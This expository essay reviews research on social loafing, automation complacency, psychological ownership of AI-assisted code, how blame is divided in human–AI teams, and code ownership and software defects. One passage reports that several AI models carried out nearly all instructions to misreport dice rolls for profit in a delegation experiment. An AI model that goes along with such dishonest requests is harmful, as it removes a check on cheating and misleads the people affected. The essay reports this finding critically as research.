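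Shared ignorance can do more damage than loafing. Suppose that 20% of faults are in a part of the system that neither of two reviewers knows about, and that each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each then catches 70% of all faults. Together they catch about 79%, compared with 91% if all their misses were independent. More reviewers with the same gap in knowledge could never catch more than 80%. The lens company could have asked three more people from the same team to approve the change, and they might all have missed the billing program however hard they looked.

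### Inspecting after another person

Cymek's task is closer to code review than shouting is, because participants had to find rare faults and only one person needed to spot each fault. They searched 320 imitation breast X-rays for the letter E, which stood for a sign of cancer, while ignoring the similar letter F. One image in ten contained an E. The images stayed blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took. A coloured frame warned them if they were too slow.

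In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked, an arrangement known as blinding. Neither inspector loafed by any measure, although Cymek had expected both to. All three groups uncovered between 87% and 90% of the images on average and spent similar amounts of time on them. For every nine Es, people working alone found 3.6, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, but these differences could be due to chance.

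Cymek then combined what the first and second inspectors found to see how pairs would have done. The pairs found 71% of the Es, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent people who each found 40% would together have found about 64%. The pairs did slightly better than that because their members happened to find a bit more individually than the people working alone did.

The second experiment had 57 participants, and this time the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from the first but that Cymek had scripted. Every E was marked in the first 240 images, and there were no marks on the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image, people working alone 7.6 and second inspectors 7.0. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. It may have come as much from extra effort by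 the first as from loafing by the second, since people have a reason to be careful when they know a colleague will see their results.

On the last 80 images, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine Es, almost the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Over the whole experiment, second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms per person, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. Pairs again did much better than individuals, finding 67% of the last nine Es against 36%.

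With about 20 people in each group, these experiments could reliably detect only large differences, so they can rule out a large amount of loafing but not a small amount. The pairs also never worked together. Cymek matched their results afterwards, and the second inspectors in the unblinded experiment never saw a real partner's marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the Es, and a second inspector who noticed that might well have searched harder.

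Other studies that Cymek reviews suggest when loafing is more serious. In a 1997 experiment, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another study, inspectors who looked for cracks in ultrasound images of a copper part did no worse when they knew that someone would inspect the images again.

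The clearest loafing appeared in a simulation of chemical production, where participants had to check quality while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked substantially less, while those who couldn't see the results did not. Pairs still found more faults than individuals. In a different chemical-plant experiment, two people supervised an automated system together, and each relied on the other so much that the pair checked no more of the system's decisions than one person did. This result concerns how much they checked, not how many faults they caught.

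Ordinary code review resembles the conditions that produced the most loafing. The colleague could see the test results and the AI reviewer's comments before he started, he had no particular reason to doubt them, and he probably had other work to do. A company could try blinding, for example by hiding automated comments until the human reviewer has finished. There is little evidence that this would catch more faults. Pairs did about equally well in Cymek's two experiments, and a Dutch study of breast screening that Cymek cites found only a marginal increase in detected cancers and slightly more false alarms. Blinding would probably help most when reviewers are busy and the first check is usually right.

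### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek and colleagues replaced the first inspector with a machine. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects, such as scratches and bad soldering. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have photographed and marked for defects, but the marks were scripted. The script marked all 72 defects on the first 240 boards, then missed 5 of the 24 on the last 80.

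Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students who worked alone, without any marks, found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it, roughly 19 seconds at the start and 11 by the end. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they had felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. A company that measured only how long its reviewers had a file open would not detect this difference.

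The result is only suggestive. It is based on five defects per person, and the reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction. That choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about .07, just above the usual limit of .05.

Even if the loss is real, the robot was well worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects by itself. If the students left its correct marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, each team caught about 94 defects, or 98%. People working alone caught about 80%, or about seventeen fewer defects. Checking less carefully would have made the students miss about one extra defect out of the 96.

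That favourable balance depends on the robot being better than the people. An AI reviewer that catches a third of serious faults, but makes its human colleague as inattentive as a reliable robot would, could easily do more harm than good. For example, a human might catch 85% of faults alone but only 66% after the AI, roughly the rates in the robot experiment. If the two miss faults independently, together they would catch about 77%, which is worse than the human alone. The outcome therefore depends on whether people adjust their attention to how good their partner is.

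### Loafing, complacency or sensible trust?

Cymek and colleagues present their result as possible social loafing, but it has at least two other explanations. One is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. This doesn't require a shared goal or shared credit, so it could affect someone solely responsible for the outcome. Another is sensible trust, which means paying less attention because there are fewer errors to find, and isn't a mistake.

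The students had good reason to trust the robot, which, as far as they could tell, had found all 72 of the first 72 defects. After 72 successes, a standard estimate puts the risk of missing the next defect at about 1 in 74, or 0.3 missed defects among the next 24. The robot actually missed five. The students had no sign from its record that it was about to get so much worse, so their lapse may be due more to the experiment's script than to their motivation.

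The robot's partners were also out of practice. Cymek's later paper describes research showing that people tend to miss things they rarely find. Students working alone had to find defects themselves on about a quarter of the boards. By the time the robot began to fail, its partners had gone through 240 boards without having to find an unmarked defect. This could have made them miss more defects even if they were trying just as hard and did not particularly trust the robot.

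A better experiment would compare a robot with a human partner who had the same record. If people checked both partners' work equally carelessly, the cause would not be specific to machines. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier study with both kinds of partner, in which people packed cotton balls into gift bags. Participants did as much work with either partner as alone, though they tended to report trying least hard with the robot. Packing bags doesn't involve checking a partner's work, so the study tests loafing but hardly tests complacency.

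If people check less carefully because no one can see their individual effort in a joint result, scoring each person on the errors they find should make them more careful. Experiments on accountability have tried to do this. Individual scoring should matter less to someone who believes the machine has already found every error.

Someone who checks less because they sensibly trust a reliable partner should use the time saved for something more useful. In the chemical production experiments, second inspectors did not work any harder on the task that was theirs alone, so their checking less looks more like loafing than good management of time.

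However, people's reactions to a partner's mistakes suggest sensible trust rather than complacency. In Cymek's unblinded X-ray experiment, second inspectors searched slightly more of each image once their partner's marks stopped, while the other groups searched less as time went on. The document checkers in the 1997 experiment were no less careful after an unreliable colleague. People in both experiments seem to have adjusted to the partner they had, whereas complacent people would be slower to react.

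The robot result fits complacency, sensible trust or lack of practice at least as well as it fits loafing. The students didn't search for less time or report feeling less responsible, the two effects you would most obviously expect from loafing. The cause matters to a company because scoring individual reviewers might stop loafing but would do little for someone who has lost practice. Planting a few known faults, as airports do when they add fake weapons to luggage scans, would give reviewers both practice and a reason to keep looking.

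Trust can also leave a group worse off even when each person's choice is reasonable. In the volunteer's dilemma with two reviewers, if the effort of reading equals a tenth of the benefit and a careful reading always finds the fault, 1% of faults get through. Adding automated tests that catch 80% of faults makes reading worth only a fifth as much. The effort then equals half the benefit, so each reviewer skips reading half the time, and both skip 25% of changes. Since the tests miss 20% of faults and both reviewers skip a quarter of those, 5% of all faults now get through, up from 1%.

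A single reviewer would still read everything, because the benefit of reading is still twice the effort. The harm comes from combining good tests with shared responsibility. This result gives some support, within limits, to Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that more automated checks can make review worse. Once the tests catch more than 90% of faults, nobody reads, but fewer than 10% of faults get through, and further improvements to the tests make the system safer. Real reviewers also don't know these figures, and most probably care about more than their own time.

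A coding agent differs from Cymek's robot in ways that could make people check more or less carefully. It explains its work in fluent prose, which may make people trust it more, but it also makes mistakes throughout the working day, so its users often see that it is fallible. Cymek and colleagues chose a physical robot because people tend to treat something with a body as a social partner, and they left software without a body to later research. If loafing depends on having a partner, it may be weaker with an agent, but complacency and sensible trust can develop with any system that has a good record.

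Asking reviewers about their own effort is unlikely to settle which of these is happening. Torka and colleagues found that people who tried harder in a team reported it, but those who tried less hard did not. Darley and Latané's students knew that others were listening but said this had not affected what they did. The second inspectors in Cymek's unblinded experiment came closest to reporting reduced effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they averaged 5.2 out of 7, compared with 6.1 for the first inspectors.

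## Do people feel less responsible for work an AI helped write?

In Cymek's study, students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked said they felt about as responsible as those who worked alone. But the robot only checked boards that someone else had made. When an AI system produces part of the work, the person using it may also stop thinking of the result as theirs. Psychologists call the feeling that something is yours "psychological ownership". A person can have or lack this feeling whether or not they wrote the work or have to answer for it.

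### Whose code it feels like

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) compared three levels of help from a coding assistant, with the same 30 participants at each level. The assistant offered minimal help at the lowest level, made substantial suggestions at the middle level, and wrote the complete code at the highest.

Each increase in the level of AI assistance made participants feel less that the code belonged to them. Their identification with it stayed about the same until the assistant wrote everything, then dropped substantially. They felt less responsible at the middle and highest levels than at the lowest, but still felt some responsibility at every level. Participants who mostly attributed ownership and responsibility to themselves at the lowest level were unsure at the middle level and mostly attributed them to the AI at the highest.

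Yet what they would tell other people changed much less. They grew less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers, but at every level they were about equally willing to explain how the code came about and to be accountable for it once it was running in a real product.

So a developer may feel that code isn't hers and still say that she will answer for it. The two are consistent if accountability comes with a job rather than with authorship, as it did for the lens company's head of engineering. But accepting accountability is easy in an experiment, where no customer will complain, and few professionals would want to tell a researcher that they refuse it. Comparing only 30 people with themselves can also reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more, so the experiment may have missed a slight fall in their willingness to accept accountability.

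It isn't clear whether people check their work because it feels like theirs or because they are willing to be accountable for it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research from before coding agents in which developers fixed roughly half of their own bugs and said the main reason was that they felt responsible for their own code. If that motive depends on the code feeling like theirs, a general willingness to be accountable may not replace it.

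*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 33 students who used coding agents. The median student read 30% of the generated code before committing it to the project, and 15 students read a fifth or less. One, faced with 100,000 lines and a deadline, felt that the project "was slipping out of my control". Students who read more of the code also felt more strongly that it was theirs, with a correlation of 0.43. Reading the code may have made it feel like theirs, feeling that it was theirs may have led them to read it, or having more time may have increased both.

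In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% among 26 students who could use Google but not AI. Half of the students without AI claimed sole authorship, but only two of those with ChatGPT did. The students with ChatGPT may well have been right, since it had presumably written much of their code. Their lower sense of ownership is a problem only if nobody else feels responsible for the rest of the code.

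Experienced programmers seem to deliberately separate responsibility for code from how much of it they read. Armin Ronacher, one of the four whose published accounts Ververs and colleagues analysed, writes that he still reviews every line and judges it as if he had written it himself. Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, but that doesn't necessarily require reading all of it. All four hold the human responsible for the outcome, yet one programmer in the same collection says he doesn't read much code these days. Two people who both say they are fully accountable can therefore mean very different amounts of checking.

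### Accountable to whom?

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers to find out where developers' sense of accountability comes from. They identified four inner drivers: personal standards, which may be stricter than the team's; professional integrity, which means doing the work properly even if nobody would notice; pride in good code; and the wish to protect one's reputation. One engineer said that her managers only wanted results and would never ask whether her code was clean, but that she kept it clean so that new developers could understand it.

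These drivers might explain Seo and colleagues' split, although neither study tested this. It is hard to take pride in code that an agent wrote. Reputation depends more on whose name is on the pull request, and integrity depends more on what an engineer thinks she owes her colleagues. An engineer who hands over the writing might therefore lose pride as a motive but keep the other two, so the code would feel less like hers but she would be just as willing to answer for it.

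People tend to describe themselves favourably in interviews, so Alami and colleagues also ran four focus groups with 23 other engineers. In the first hour of each session, participants reviewed short pieces of Python code written by the researchers, playing roles such as a junior developer reviewing a senior colleague's code. Before the session, most had written that pride made them feel accountable. In the group they played this down, and when the moderator asked why, they said it was to reach agreement. They also began to describe responsibility as shared by author and reviewer. One said that by approving a change he was "also on the line at that point, not just the author".

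Alami and colleagues call this a shift from individual to collective accountability and regard it as a strength of review between colleagues. It could also be how diffusion begins. If the author keeps all of her responsibility when the reviewer takes some on, both have full reason to be careful, but she may instead become less careful because the reviewer is now responsible too. The focus groups don't show which happens, because the researchers recorded what participants said about accountability and did not measure how many faults they found.

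In the second hour, participants discussed ChatGPT (GPT-4) reviews of code that 18 of them had brought. Many praised the comments, and one said they covered security problems he might not have thought of. But several said they would take ChatGPT's suggestions less seriously than a colleague's, partly because nobody can hold a model accountable.

Participants disagreed about how AI review would affect the author. One engineer said that if a model reviewed her code, she would be "the only person responsible". Another expected less accountability, because no reputation or personal pride would be at stake. Both could be right, since an author with an AI reviewer has nobody to share the blame with, which should make her more careful, but she also has no colleague to impress. Several participants suggested using a model to filter out obvious mistakes before a human review, as the lens company did.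 The author would then still have a colleague to impress, but she would also have someone else to rely on.

The sessions were only simulations. The researchers hired freelancers for $60 each, so participants had little reason to care about their reputation in the group. They reviewed code live on Zoom, whereas most reviewers write comments at different times. The ChatGPT discussion always came second, after an hour of talk about accountability that may have influenced it.

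The sessions also used an early model, as they took place in February 2024. One participant complained that ChatGPT could not see the rest of the code base. Current coding agents can search a whole code base, so that complaint mostly no longer applies, and participants might trust a current AI reviewer more. But the objection about accountability does not depend on how good the model is.

### What developers say in surveys

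Developers seem to expect that they will still be responsible for what AI produces. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. They typically spent about three hours a week on code review, and 47% expected to spend more in five years while only 23% expected to spend less, even though many thought AI would take over routine checks. Several wanted human review to continue so that somebody would be responsible, and one mentioned the risk of lawsuits. Another predicted that people would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

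In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), 89.2% of respondents said that they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% said that the assistant did. If the same people answered both questions, at least 85% must have assigned the duty to both. That may be reasonable if it means that the tool should filter its output and the developer should check the result. But it also means that each developer can rely on the tool, and these answers don't show whether respondents carry out their own duty.

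Making people feel more accountable can also have a drawback. Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*, interviewed 26 developers who contribute to open-source AI software, which anyone may use and improve. A strong sense of accountability went along with better code, but it discouraged people from contributing. A project that depends on volunteers may therefore end up with fewer contributors, though an employer can still assign the work.

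### Signing a text that doesn't feel like one's own

People may also put their name to work that they do not feel is theirs. Camargo describes a 2024 experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people could feel little ownership of AI-generated text and still publicly declare themselves its authors. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect. Similarly, four of the 33 programming students in *Is This Code Mine?* would put a project in their portfolio even though they did not feel it was theirs. Five agreed that the code reflected their ideas but denied that it was their code, and one comment was "The ideas are mine; the code is the agent's."

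Some people are willing to disclose the help, however. Most of the students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* said they would acknowledge ChatGPT or list it as an author of some kind, and Seo and colleagues' participants were willing to describe how they had produced their code. But researchers had asked them directly about credit. A lawyer signing a filing has no such prompt, and the form has room for a lawyer's name but not for an account of who drafted each paragraph. A signature can therefore make someone accountable without being good evidence that they feel like the author or have read the text.

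People seem to feel more ownership of writing done with AI when they put more effort into the prompt. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) reports two experiments with short stories of 150 to 200 words. People felt less ownership of stories they wrote with AI, but writing longer prompts partly made up for this. The researchers reason that a detailed prompt takes time and energy and leaves more of the writer in the text.

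The lens company's engineer typed four sentences. If a rule had required her to write a page of instructions, the change might have felt more like hers. She might also have mentioned payment, which would have helped regardless of how she felt. But stories are quite different from billing systems, and a stronger sense of ownership could also make an author defensive about criticism. The experiments measured ownership, so they can't show whether people with longer prompts would have found more mistakes.

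### Handing over a task and the blame for it

If people feel less responsible for what an AI does on their behalf, they may also ask it for things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dice game. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported each result. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so an honest person would earn about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

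When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- **Explicit rules.** Participants specified what the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- **Examples.** Participants chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on. About 50% chose the honest set.
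- **A goal.** Participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from it without spelling out a lie, and so can still see themselves as honest. But honesty also fell when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't fully explain the cheating. The 15% figure should be read with care because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as at least a partial cheat, and such a person may have felt they were compromising rather than lying.

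The result was milder when people instructed AI in ordinary language, as most now do. In this experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more often than the human. Delegation and vagueness may therefore matter more than whether the delegate is a machine.

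About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they earned more by obeying. By contrast, Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A strongly worded ban on misreporting the dice reduced compliance considerably. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant who might refuse is a check on the person giving instructions, and a company that replaces the assistant with an AI agent may lose that check without noticing.

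The experiment concerns deliberate cheating for small sums, while most failures in joint work involve no dishonesty. Nobody at the lens company wanted to overcharge customers. But a vague request could protect a careless person's self-image in the same way it protects a dishonest person's. An engineer who asks an agent to "make sure it's properly tested" can feel she has dealt with testing even though she hasn't decided what the tests should cover.

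### How observers divide the blame

After a failure, other people's judgements of responsibility matter too. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI system than to one whose partner is another human. One might have expected the opposite, since many people distrust AI and the human involved has a reason to blame it. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error but did not establish which of the two had caused it. Some participants imagined that they were the employee, and others judged the employee from outside. They divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the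 employee.

| Who was judged, and for what | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discrimination (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Oneself, loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
| Oneself, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |
| Someone else, falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
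| Someone else, discrimination | 64 | 55 |

People who imagined sharing the work with a colleague put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the colleague. With an AI partner, the share they took on themselves as the employee was 7 to 13 points higher every time, and the seriousness of the harm made little difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human had more freedom to act than the AI, and this belief statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the second experiment. The researchers found no evidence that people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth, or that beliefs about whether the AI has a mind explained the result.

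Different baselines may explain why this finding seems to contradict Seo and colleagues, whose participants felt less responsible as the AI did more. Seo and colleagues compared a lot of AI help with very little, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. The findings could both be true if people who work with an AI feel less responsible than they would working alone, but more responsible than they would working with another person.

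The same figures are less reassuring when the human shares are added together. Two human colleagues share all 100 points. When an AI system replaces one of them, the remaining employee gets about 65 points and the other 35 go to the AI, which can't be held accountable. The employee's individual share rises, but the total assigned to people falls by about a third. This is partly a result of the slider, which didn't let participants hold both partners fully responsible or give any points to the bank's managers or the AI's supplier.

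People also disagreed much more about AI partners. For the falsified information, the standard deviation of the answers was 23 points with an AI partner and 11 with a colleague. Most observers evidently settle on a nearly even split between two people but have no similar default for a person and a machine. Members of a team may therefore have quite different ideas of who would be to blame, and not discover this until something goes wrong.

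Participants only imagined these cases, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. The stories also didn't specify the cause, so they can't show how people would divide blame if both partners had clearly made a mistake. If the effect depends on seeing AI as a constrained tool, it may shrink as agents work with less direction. A coding agent that plans, writes and submits a change appears to have more freedom than a loan-scoring system.

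The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) used stories about bail decisions to test several meanings separately. Participants assigned some kinds of responsibility more to humans than to AI systems, both as advisers to a judge and as decision-makers. For answerability, the difference between human and AI advisers was only marginal, and there was no similar trend among decision-makers.

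How responsible people consider someone may not determine how severely they punish them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice from either a human or an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, they assigned 37.8 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI, which left the decision-maker slightly more responsible when the advice came from an AI. But participants did not punish decision-makers any less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. A two-point difference may be too small to affect punishment, so the larger differences Nyilasy and colleagues found could still matter to a manager deciding whom to discipline.

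## Does software without a clear owner fail more often?

The experiments on ownership and blame are short, and nobody has to maintain what the participants produce. Software projects, however, keep years of records of who changed each file and what later broke. Researchers have used these records to test whether code fails more often when no one person has done most of the work on it. It usually does, but they disagree about how much of this is due to the lack of a clear owner and how much to the kind of code that many people have to work on.

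### Counting commits

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). More than 2,000 developers had built the two systems, which consist of thousands of program files called binaries. For each binary, the researchers counted every developer's commits, which are recorded changes to the code. A binary's "ownership" figure is the largest share of its commits made by any one developer, and anyone who made less than 5% is a minor contributor. For example, 17 engineers made 918 commits to one Windows library, abocomp.dll. The most active engineer made 379, so the library's ownership figure is 41%. Four others each made at least 5% of the commits, and the remaining twelve were minor contributors.

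The measure bases ownership on who changes the code, on the assumption that whoever changes it most knows it best and looks after it. This owner isn't necessarily the named person or team that must answer for the code. Bird and colleagues expected more failures where the top contributor's share was small. They also expected more where there were many minor contributors, since each would know little about the code and somebody would have to check and coordinate all their changes.

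The number of minor contributors to a binary correlated very strongly with failures found before release, with rank correlations of 0.86 in Vista and 0.93 in Windows 7. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the binaries by minor contributors and by failures gave exactly the same order. No other measure that Microsoft collected correlated more strongly with these failures. As expected, binaries whose top contributor had a larger share tended to have fewer failures, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.49 in Vista and −0.29 in Windows 7.

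But large, frequently changed programs tend to have both more contributors and more faults. Bacchelli's lecture *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, which reproduces much of the study, compares two anonymised Windows libraries. The first had eight contributors, four of them minor, and the top contributor's share was 49%. The second had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and the top contributor's share was 22%. The second library had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many after, but it was also larger, and developers had changed far more of its code.

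Bird and colleagues therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates what one factor adds once others are taken into account. They first modelled each binary's failures using its size, its complexity and its churn, meaning how much of its code had changed. They then added the number of minor contributors. The figures that Bacchelli reproduces show how much of the variation in failures each model explained:

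| Failures | Size, churn and complexity | With minor contributors added |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, before release | 26% | 46% |
| Vista, after release | 29% | 41% |
| Windows 7, before release | 24% | 70% |
| Windows 7, after release | 18% | 21% |

Customers had reported few failures in Windows 7 by then, which may explain the weak result in the last row. Bird and colleagues also suggest that extra testing before release may have removed some of the difference.

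Once the model included the numbers of minor and major contributors, adding the top contributor's share improved it by at most two percentage points. The total number of contributors did nearly as well as the number of minor ones. For Windows 7 before release, the total explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for minor contributors. So even in the original study, much of the apparent effect of ownership could be an effect of the number of people.

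### Replications

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the study at Microsoft on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They looked at source files and directories rather than binaries, because a manager can't sensibly split a binary just to give each part an owner. Few people touch any one file, so they counted anyone with less than half of its commits as a minor contributor. In all four products, files with more minor contributors tended to have more bugs (correlations between 0.26 and 0.50). Weakly owned files, in which nobody had made half of the commits, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

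That last figure probably makes ownership look more important than it is. By this definition, a file can be weakly owned only if at least three people have changed it, and most files had only one or two contributors in a release. The comparison is therefore largely between frequently edited files and rarely edited ones. Greiler and colleagues did check whether the number of edits alone could explain their results. When they used only that number to identify faulty directories, just 19% of those flagged had needed a bug fix, compared with 75% to 85% of those flagged using ownership.

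Results from open-source software are more mixed. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a link between ownership and quality in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser as well as in Windows Vista, though its strength varied. Greiler and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which files changed by more than nine developers had 16 times the risk of a security flaw. They also cite a study in which including the number of developers improved fault predictions only moderately.

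Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, tried to replicate the Windows result on seven Java systems and mostly failed. Even with the most favourable settings, the correlation between minor contributors and faults exceeded 0.5 in only three of the seven, and a module's size was usually a better predictor of faults. After they controlled for size, the remaining correlation was moderate at best.

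Their data had weaknesses, since older version-control systems often credit a volunteer's work to whoever added it to the code base, and automatic methods of counting bugs miss many fixes. So Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects*, chose seven new projects, including Rails and jQuery, and identified the bug fixes by hand. The number of minor contributors correlated with bugs in every project, at between 0.56 and 0.80. But it also correlated with the total number of developers at 0.90 or higher, which made the two measures nearly interchangeable. In five of the seven projects, adding the top contributor's share to a model that already included size, changes and number of developers barely improved it.

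A small share of commits may also mean different things in the two settings. Most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one binary, so a minor contributor to one binary was usually an expert in another. In the open-source projects, between 50% and 79% of developers were minor contributors to everything they worked on. Many of them may have fixed one bug, had the fix checked by one of the project's few central developers, and left.

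*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) found that in nine projects at the software company Brightsquid, minor contributors were only weakly linked to bugs, while a high share of work by the top contributor was strongly linked to better code. In Windows, by contrast, minor contributors had mattered more than the top contributor's share.

Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, counted lines instead of commits to study who had written the specific code involved in bugs. Foucault and colleagues cite the study as evidence for shared ownership, because the faulty code was strongly associated with a single developer's work, but Bird and colleagues describe its findings as similar to their own.

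*Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that earlier studies may contradict each other because they measure ownership differently, in which case the conflicting findings could both be right. Suppose thirty people each add one function to a file and never touch anyone else's. Every line has a single author, but the file has no main contributor. A bug in that file would count against strong ownership if a study counts lines, and against weak ownership if it counts commits.

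### Owning code by reviewing it

A senior developer who reviews most changes to a program but writes few of them would be a minor contributor by Bird and colleagues' measure. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) tried to correct this in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*. They split the credit for reviewing each change equally among its reviewers, then divided each person's total by the number of changes. Someone who reviewed 40 of a module's 100 changes, each with one other person, would have a review share of 20%. As with writing, they treated 5% as the boundary between a minor and a major role.

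The study covered six releases of two open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, and included only modules in which every change had been reviewed. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors wrote none of its changes but helped review 21% to 39% of them. Between 13% and 58% of the people who wrote little were major reviewers.

Modules that had defects after release tended to have a larger proportion of people who had written and reviewed little, while modules without defects tended to have more people who wrote little but reviewed a lot. After controlling for size, churn and how widely changes were spread across files, the proportion who had done little of either still predicted defects in five of the six releases. But this proportion was so closely correlated with the number of contributors that Thongtanunam and colleagues had to leave that number out of their model. Some of the effect may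 therefore come from how many people were involved, as it may in the projects Foucault and colleagues studied.

In a 2014 study of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, McIntosh and colleagues estimated that a component whose changes received little participation from reviewers could have up to five more defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis and found that the link depended heavily on which other variables the model included. Models without any measure of reviewing fitted about as well as those with one. It is plausible that reviewing gives people a kind of ownership, but the statistical evidence is fairly fragile.

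### Does weak ownership cause the defects?

All of these studies found correlations, which could also arise if faulty code attracts more contributors. When a program keeps failing, people from several teams may each make one or two commits to fix it and then leave. They would all count as minor contributors, but the faults would have existed before they arrived.

Another possibility is that unclear ownership and faults share a cause, and neither leads to the other. Bird and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes a playback library she doesn't normally work on because she has to fix media playback in a web browser. Code that many other programs depend on will attract contributors like her, and it may have more faults simply because it performs a harder task.

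Some evidence makes the first of these explanations less likely. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out when they counted a file's contributors, and including the fixes hardly changed their results. People who came only to fix bugs therefore can't account for the whole link between contributors and bugs. But the researchers still counted work done to redesign troubled code. They also measured contributors and bugs over the same release, so they can't show which came first.

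Failures after release can't have prompted the commits that went into the product, because they came later. In Vista, the number of minor contributors explained an extra 12 percentage points of the variation in these failures, but in Windows 7 it explained only three. Even in Vista, a long-standing difficulty in the code could have both brought in extra people before release and caused failures after it.

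A deliberate change in ownership would be better evidence. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) compared bugs before and after the company changed how it assigned work in March 2020. Adding minor contributors to a model based on code measures explained another 18.8% of the variation in bugs before the change and another 4.5% afterwards. The paper takes this drop as evidence that the new arrangement reduced the harm done by minor contributors.

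The figures don't really support that conclusion. Code measures alone explained about 64% of the variation before the change and about 91% after it, the published results imply, which left much less for anything else to explain. Minor contributors accounted for about half of the remainder in both periods. The change may still have helped, but the fall from 18.8% to 4.5% in the variation they explained doesn't show that it did. March 2020 was also when the pandemic disrupted working life almost everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to trust anyway.

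Interviews at Microsoft suggest that commit counts also miss an important part of responsibility. The Office team discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers worked on many different files, but an expert in each area heard about every change and approved it. When Greiler and colleagues showed engineers a list of weakly owned files, the engineers were not surprised by many of them and saw little need to handle those differently. They worried about the files they had not expected several people to be editing.

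Greiler and colleagues call the first arrangement collective ownership and suspect that the unexpected files had no owner at all. The two could look the same in a commit history. The researchers expected quality to be worse where nobody was accountable, but they did not compare bug counts between the two groups. They recommend giving files without a clear owner someone who knows about every change but doesn't have to make them all. They also warn against imposing strong ownership everywhere, because it stops other people from learning the code.

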